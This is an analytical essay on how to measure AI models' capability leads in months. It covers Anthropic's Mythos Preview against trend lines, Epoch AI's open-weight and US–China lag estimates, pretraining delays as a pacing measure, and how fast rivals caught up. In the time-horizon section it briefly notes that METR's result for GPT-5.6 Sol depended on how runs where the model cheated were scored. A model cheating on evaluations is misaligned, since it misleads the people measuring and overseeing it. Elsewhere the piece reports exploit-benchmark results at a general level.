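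Progress also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers still have to wait for. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, so two months of work would yield 2.4 months of progress. Anthropic estimates that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace, so two months of work would yield less than four months of progress. Greenblatt thinks a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, but Anthropic has said that doubling the pace would take a gain of around forty times. On either view, AI assistance falls well short of explaining the jump.

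Anthropic reached the same conclusion by interviewing the people who made the advances, who had worked with earlier, weaker models. In a passage of the system card that TheZvi quotes, the company called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic considered the interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to back up in public, because the details would help competitors. It gave more details to outside reviewers.

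This is compatible with the view that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was bigger. Anthropic was answering whether people or AI had made the advance, and finding out how to train a larger model well is human research. TheZvi combines the two explanations by saying that Anthropic worked out how to make good use of a model of that size. On this view, Mythos Preview fits the old trend once you allow for its size and the time that had passed, and what changed was the renewed ability to increase size.

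The evidence that Mythos Preview is a larger model is decent but indirect. According to leaked information, it belongs to a new tier called Capybara, above Opus in both size and ability. Todd also took its price per token, five times that of Opus 4.6, as a sign of size, but price is an imperfect guide. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview did slightly better than Opus 4.6 with about a fifth of the tokens, so the total cost was about the same. Anthropic could therefore have charged that price for a smaller model and still offered customers a fair deal.

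Knowing that a model is larger also isn't enough to work out how much computing power went into training it, because that depends on the amount of training data too. No reliable estimate is public. One rough figure is 10²⁷ operations, about where Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute would put a frontier model of that date, so the run may have been ordinary for the industry. It could still have been unusually large for Anthropic if the company's earlier runs were below that trend.

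That would fit the scores fairly well. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend but only a month or two ahead of the industry's, which is roughly where a company should end up if it catches up with its rivals in computing power. Opus 4.7, presumably in the old size class, was back near Anthropic's old trend line, which also fits. If Anthropic had found better methods for models of every size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the methods arrived too late for it.

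Two other explanations look weaker. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom TheZvi quotes, complained that Mythos Preview was "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than the model before it. Yet its score rose from 75% to 89% on LAB-Bench FigQA, which asks about figures in biology papers, and from 83% to 93% on ScreenSpot, which tests finding the right item on a computer screen. These are Anthropic's own results, but they cover much more than coding. Todd also allowed for a fluke, which was reasonable when there was only one such model, but the later Mythos models scored high as well.

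Most likely, then, Anthropic's researchers learned to train a larger model and the company paid for a larger run. If so, we can infer little from the five months about how long Anthropic had worked on the model, or how fast. A rival with enough chips and similar know-how might need much less than five months to match the model, while one without them might need more.

### A month at the fitted pace

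A month of lead is also a measure of capability, equal to how much the trend line rises in a calendar month. That rise reflects everything the developers behind the line were doing, including hiring and buying chips. If they start doing less of it, the line will rise more slowly, and a month of lead will represent a smaller gain in capability.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. Since compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, their growth rates must be proportional in this model. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

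A model two doublings above the trend is seven months ahead when horizons double every 105 days. If the industry's computing power starts to grow half as fast, each doubling takes 210 days and the same model is 14 months ahead, although its developer has done nothing more. This assumes that horizons double at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power, which fails if AI becomes so good at research that software can keep improving quickly without more chips. The paper sets that possibility aside, a choice it describes as contestable.

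If progress doubles in speed, one calendar year covers two years on the old trend line, so a lead can seem to grow when it hasn't. If one company always reaches each score exactly six months after the leader, and both gain a point a month, it is six points behind. Then the leader doubles its pace, and the follower does the same six months later. The follower is now 12 points behind, and an analyst who still uses the old slope will report that the lead has grown from six months to a year, though it is still six months in calendar time.

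It is just as easy to miss a shrinking gap. If the pace doubles while the follower stays six points behind, the calendar gap shrinks from six months to three, but the old trend line still shows six.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic's November 2026 delay is a useful test because the calendar time is known. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks. Anthropic's scores on its internal capability index, the AECI, have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 3.3 points. One might therefore expect everything that follows to arrive six weeks late.

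Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, by contrast, used their model of AI progress to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think this estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give less than a week.

The main reason is that Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a slowdown has to reduce one of the inputs to AI development or make developers use them less efficiently. These inputs include training compute, compute for experiments, and human or automated labour. A pretraining delay holds back training compute for a few weeks. Meanwhile, researchers can keep running experiments and finding better algorithms with help from AI models, and can give existing base models more reinforcement learning.

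When pretraining starts again, the company can use what it has learned in the meantime. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect the same under OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss. Once a company was free to use the methods it had stored up, it could quickly return to near the original trend. They also find it plausible that further training alone would be enough to turn today's base models into an AI that matches the best human researchers. If so, the date of the next base model matters even less.

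AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the two extremes of what could happen after a company pauses. In one, the company catches up with an underlying curve of progress. In the other, it resumes progress at its old rate and stays behind by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between.

Suppose that without the delay, Anthropic's next model would have come out on 1 April with 180 points, exactly on the company's trend line, and that it now comes out six weeks later. If progress only resumes at the old rate, the model still scores 180. The line has risen to 183.3 by then, so the model is six weeks behind trend. If Anthropic catches up completely, the model scores 183.3 and is on the line, and nobody could tell from the chart that there had been a delay. A loss of two or three days would put it about 0.2 points below the line, a tenth of the usual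 error bar. (The next model could well fall further behind than that at first, since the AI Futures Project's estimate is for capabilities that arrive later.)

A shorter wait of a different kind has a larger effect in the same group's modelling. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland and colleagues project that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day wait.

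The waiting period applies to each new model and slows research, because researchers have to keep working with an older model. Gould and Bostock still consider the effect small, since the older model is only slightly behind. The effect is much larger when research inputs are cut far more deeply. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

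All these figures come from one group's simulations or model, and their distributions are wide. The estimate of two to three days also depends on how Anthropic uses the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. If so, the delay may barely set it back. Another commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which reduces an input to development and could set it back more than the delay.

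Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" can also be right, because he was comparing it with the few months that usually separate US companies. That comparison depends on when the next model arrives. Anthropic may have to compete for six weeks with an older model than it had planned. If it then catches up, it falls behind only temporarily, and dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time as they would have otherwise.

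### Months as a measure of size

The size of a jump is still easier to grasp in months than in index points. Readers get a fair idea of the size if they are told that Mythos Preview was above the trend line by as much as Claude models usually gain in five months, and this description makes no claim about how Anthropic did it. Months also allow rough comparisons between measures that have no common unit, such as ECI points and doublings of a time horizon.

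Trend lines can also correct a false impression of sudden progress. In a comment that TheZvi quotes, the writer Scott Alexander points out that anyone can make steady progress look sudden by choosing a worse benchmark. If an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains a point a year, its score on tasks that need an IQ of 120 stays at 0% for twenty years and then jumps to 100%, even though the AI was never ahead of its own trend.

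TheZvi accepts the point about charts but replies that tasks above a threshold are sometimes the ones that matter. In cybersecurity, a lead of a few months may be enough to take a model from almost building a working attack to finishing one, which would make it far more dangerous.

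## Checking a lead against when other models caught up

Every lead described so far depends on extending a trend line past the last data point. An analyst who is willing to wait can instead measure the catch-up time, which is the time between the new model's date and the date another model reaches the same score. This requires no slope and doesn't depend on the units of the scale, but defenders need an answer before another model catches up.

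Analysts can measure a lag straight away, by finding how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The lag can differ a lot from the catch-up time, which people often use it to forecast. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a score of 150, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's list scored 145.8. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so the lag was less than four months. Yet Chinese models took eight months to catch up with GPT-5. GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point in early April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it two weeks later. The catch-up time was longer because it depended on how fast Chinese models improved after August, while the lag depended on how fast US models had improved before then.

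### How Epoch AI measures a lag

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the closed frontier. It measured the lag as the time since the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

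To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. An open model can therefore count as caught up when the closed model is probably still better.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points. The gap varied widely and sometimes closed. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. The Llama model scored two points lower than Claude, but the two were statistically indistinguishable.

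Epoch AI gives two reasons why four months may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The four months are therefore how far open models trail the public frontier, and a company with a stronger private model is further ahead of them.

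### Why 8 points came to four months

At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should mean a lag of nearly seven months. Most of the difference comes from the rule about ties. Epoch AI says the lag would be six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. Six months is the fairer figure to compare, because dividing a gap by a slope also ignores ties.

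Faster progress at the frontier does not explain the difference. To gain 8 points in four months, the frontier would have to rise 24 points a year. The record rose 5.9 points in the five months between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, almost exactly the usual pace. Epoch AI's own example of an 8-point gap is between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

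The frontier rises in steps, which can account for the rest of the difference. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 159.35. The table shows how far behind Kimi was, measured by three methods, on the day of that record and on the last day of Epoch AI's analysis.

| Method | 23 April | 28 May |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap divided by 14 points a year | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |
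| Lag, with no allowance for ties | 5.1 months | 6.3 months |
| Lag, if Kimi K2.6 ties with GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.5 months | 3.7 months |

The first row stays the same because no model set a new record in those five weeks. The second row counts from 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from about 150 to 153.5. Nearly two points of Kimi's gap opened that day, which the conversion counts as more than a month and a half of progress. In the third row, Kimi's 151.6 counts as equal to GPT-5.2 Pro's 154.2, so the lag starts only in February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex raised the record again.

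The estimated lag also depends on whether the analyst counts from the start or the end of a period when the record was flat. The record stayed at about 150 from August to November 2025, and Epoch AI counts from the end of that period. By that rule, a model that scored 150 in late April 2026 was about five months behind. If the analyst counts from the day GPT-5 first reached 150, the model was more than eight months behind. The second figure is the catch-up time, and it is the one to compare with a claimed lead.

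Under the tie rule, noisier scores give shorter lags. A model with few benchmark results has wide error bars, so it can tie with models well ahead of it. The strict six-month figure is therefore safer for judging how long a head start lasts.

### Seven months between the US and China

Epoch AI found in another analysis that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been an average of 7 months behind. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

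Chinese models lag by seven months and open-weight models by four, though the two analyses largely follow the same models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The analyses use different rules and cover different periods. The US–China analysis treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point, and its data stop around the end of 2025. Under a strict rule, the open-weight lag is six months, which is close to the Chinese figure.

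Refitting the index can also change a catch-up date. In the scores behind the US–China analysis, no Chinese model had passed o3. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and o3 scored 146.8. In the Epoch AI list from the following spring, they score 146.5 and 147.3, close enough to count as equal under the one-point rule. By the newer scores, DeepSeek caught up on 1 December 2025, seven and a half months after o3 came out, although neither model had changed.

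### When others matched Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview appeared to be one or two months ahead of the industry's trend on the ECI, about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, and between three weeks and seven months ahead in cyber capability. Enough time has passed to check some of these figures.

#### On the ECI

Mythos Preview never received an official public score, but Point Estimate's two reconstructions put it at 160.35 and 161.5. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after the announcement and scored 159.35, with an interval from 155.8 to 167.5. The two models are almost certainly tied under the statistical rule that Epoch AI uses for open models.

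The first public model to reach about the same score outright was Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, two months after Mythos Preview. ProPakistani reported that it scored 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, giving Anthropic the record for the first time since June 2024. Lee reports a score of 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. METR tested Sol in June, so a rival had a model of that strength within three months of Mythos Preview. These scores come from different fits, so each comparison could be off by a point or so.

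This history fits a lead of one or two months over the industry fairly well. A five-month lead implied that Anthropic, at its old pace, would reach the score in about mid-September, and Fable 5 reached it three months earlier. That doesn't make the original calculation wrong, since it assumed that the old pace would continue. METR later found that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and at that pace a five-month lead shrinks to less than three months. Fable 5 also had an advantage over a rival's model, because its developer had already built Mythos Preview.

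#### In cyber capability

Epoch AI's seven-month estimate implied that the trend would reach Mythos Preview's level in early November 2026, with a 90% interval from early July 2026 to May 2027. Anthropic improved on the model much sooner, releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June. The new model completed 36.7% of the attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

Rivals took longer to catch up. In mid-June, Epoch AI still considered Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, whose launch the newsletter Latent Space covered in early September, scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI had therefore matched Mythos Preview on that benchmark within five months. It may have done so earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 78.5%.

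One benchmark is limited evidence of when a rival caught up. OpenAI ran the test itself, and it acknowledged that models might have seen old software weaknesses in training, so it also tested Astra on weaknesses from the previous three months. If ExploitBench is a fair guide, a rival needed between two and five months to catch up. That would make Point Estimate's three weeks too short and Epoch AI's seven months somewhat too long, though five months is well inside Epoch AI's interval.

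Defenders also need to know when attackers can download such a model. The IAPS policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites the seven-month Chinese lag to argue that these abilities will not stay only in the United States. Seven months after the announcement would be early November. On 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model in a Chinese series, had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

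The timing doesn't confirm the forecast, though it is striking. GLM 5.3 worked backwards from patches that had not yet reached users. The patches strongly hinted at where the weaknesses were, so GLM 5.3 could do this without matching Mythos Preview. The seven-month lag is also an average for general capability, and cyber skills may not spread at the same speed.

#### On time horizon

This measure doesn't give a firm catch-up date. METR's interval for the early version of Mythos Preview was very wide, and its June result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. OpenAI had probably caught up within three months if runs with cheating are left out, but may not have if they count as failures.

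AISI's cyber tasks can't settle the question either, because Mythos Preview has a perfect record on the longest ones and a later model could only match it. A saturated test makes catch-up times look too short, because two models with perfect scores appear equal even if one is much stronger.

AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" its earlier trends in cyber time horizon. Because the two models came from different companies and rose above the trend line within about two weeks of each other, the line may be too shallow. AISI said it was unclear whether the two results marked a new, faster trend. If they did, much of each model's apparent lead came from comparing it with an outdated line, and the other company's model had the same lead.

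### Four months that lasted eight days

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced both models on 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, five points above GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes a little over four months to gain five points, so it would ordinarily have reached 174 in March 2027. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

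OpenAI can't have developed GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so it must have had the model, or something close to it, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. By the trend line, Fable 5.2 was four months ahead of the previous public record, but Anthropic was never four months ahead of OpenAI's best model.

Even the five-point gap has to be calculated from scores on the same version of the scale. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 166 in September, but Epoch AI changed its fitting method in November, as Barry explains, so 166 and 174 probably belong to different versions. Subtracting one from the other would give a gap of 8 points, or nearly seven months.

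The dates and scores in Epoch AI's list allow the same comparison for earlier records, to check whether a difference this large between a converted lead and the actual catch-up time is unusual. "Rival" here means a released model from another company.

| Record-setter | Gain over the old record | Gain in months, at 14 points a year | First rival to match it | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.1 points | 2.7 | GPT-5.2 | 0.8 months |
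| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.7 | 0.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.7 | 1.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 0.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.1 | 0.9 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.6 | 1.4 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 4.3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 days or less |

For the first six models, the average converted gain is 1.3 months and the average actual time is 1.4 months. These averages agree almost automatically because successive gains add up to the frontier's total rise over the period. The conversion is unreliable for individual models. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gain in the table before November, but OpenAI matched it in 23 days.

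That row also shows how easily the comparison can change. In the scores behind Epoch AI's US–China analysis, GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro, and no rival matched Gemini 3 Pro until February 2026. That lead of 2.6 months is almost exactly what the conversion predicts. Most gains in the table are smaller than the error bars on the scores, so another refit could change several of the dates.

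A model can also catch up overall but remain behind in a particular field. When GPT-6 Astra took the record in September, it was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the main index but three points behind on Lee's version for software engineering (164 against 167). Two months later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on a benchmark covering eleven fields, but called GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. For a company that mainly wants an AI programmer, OpenAI may not have caught up.

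### Rivals with private models

A catch-up time is usually measured from one announcement to another, so it doesn't show when the second company first had an equally good model. Epoch AI's list labels the version of GPT-5.5 Pro it tested "pre-release", so OpenAI had the model before its release on 23 April. If OpenAI had GPT-5.5 Pro ready by 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview was level with its nearest rival, or a point or two above it, that day.

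The error can also go the other way. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, so counting from February would lengthen the catch-up time if that version was already as strong. The table of records has the same problem. Rivals took more than three months to match GPT-5.4 Pro if only released models count, but about one month if Mythos Preview counts too. In that case, GPT-5.5 Pro probably never led, since Mythos Preview's estimated score was already higher.

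Announcing a model's score may also shorten the time rivals take to catch up. Rivals learn that the score is possible and have a reason to release a model they were holding back, so a short catch-up time could partly reflect a hurried launch. If a developer keeps both the model and its score secret, rivals don't learn this, and outsiders have no score to check.

Mythos Preview is the only unreleased model with both a widely reported lead and several months of later releases to compare it with. Epoch AI's interval for the model's cyber lead was so wide that any catch-up time from 3 to 13 months would have been consistent with it. Finding out whether such estimates tend to overstate leads would take many more cases, with every model scored on the same tests.
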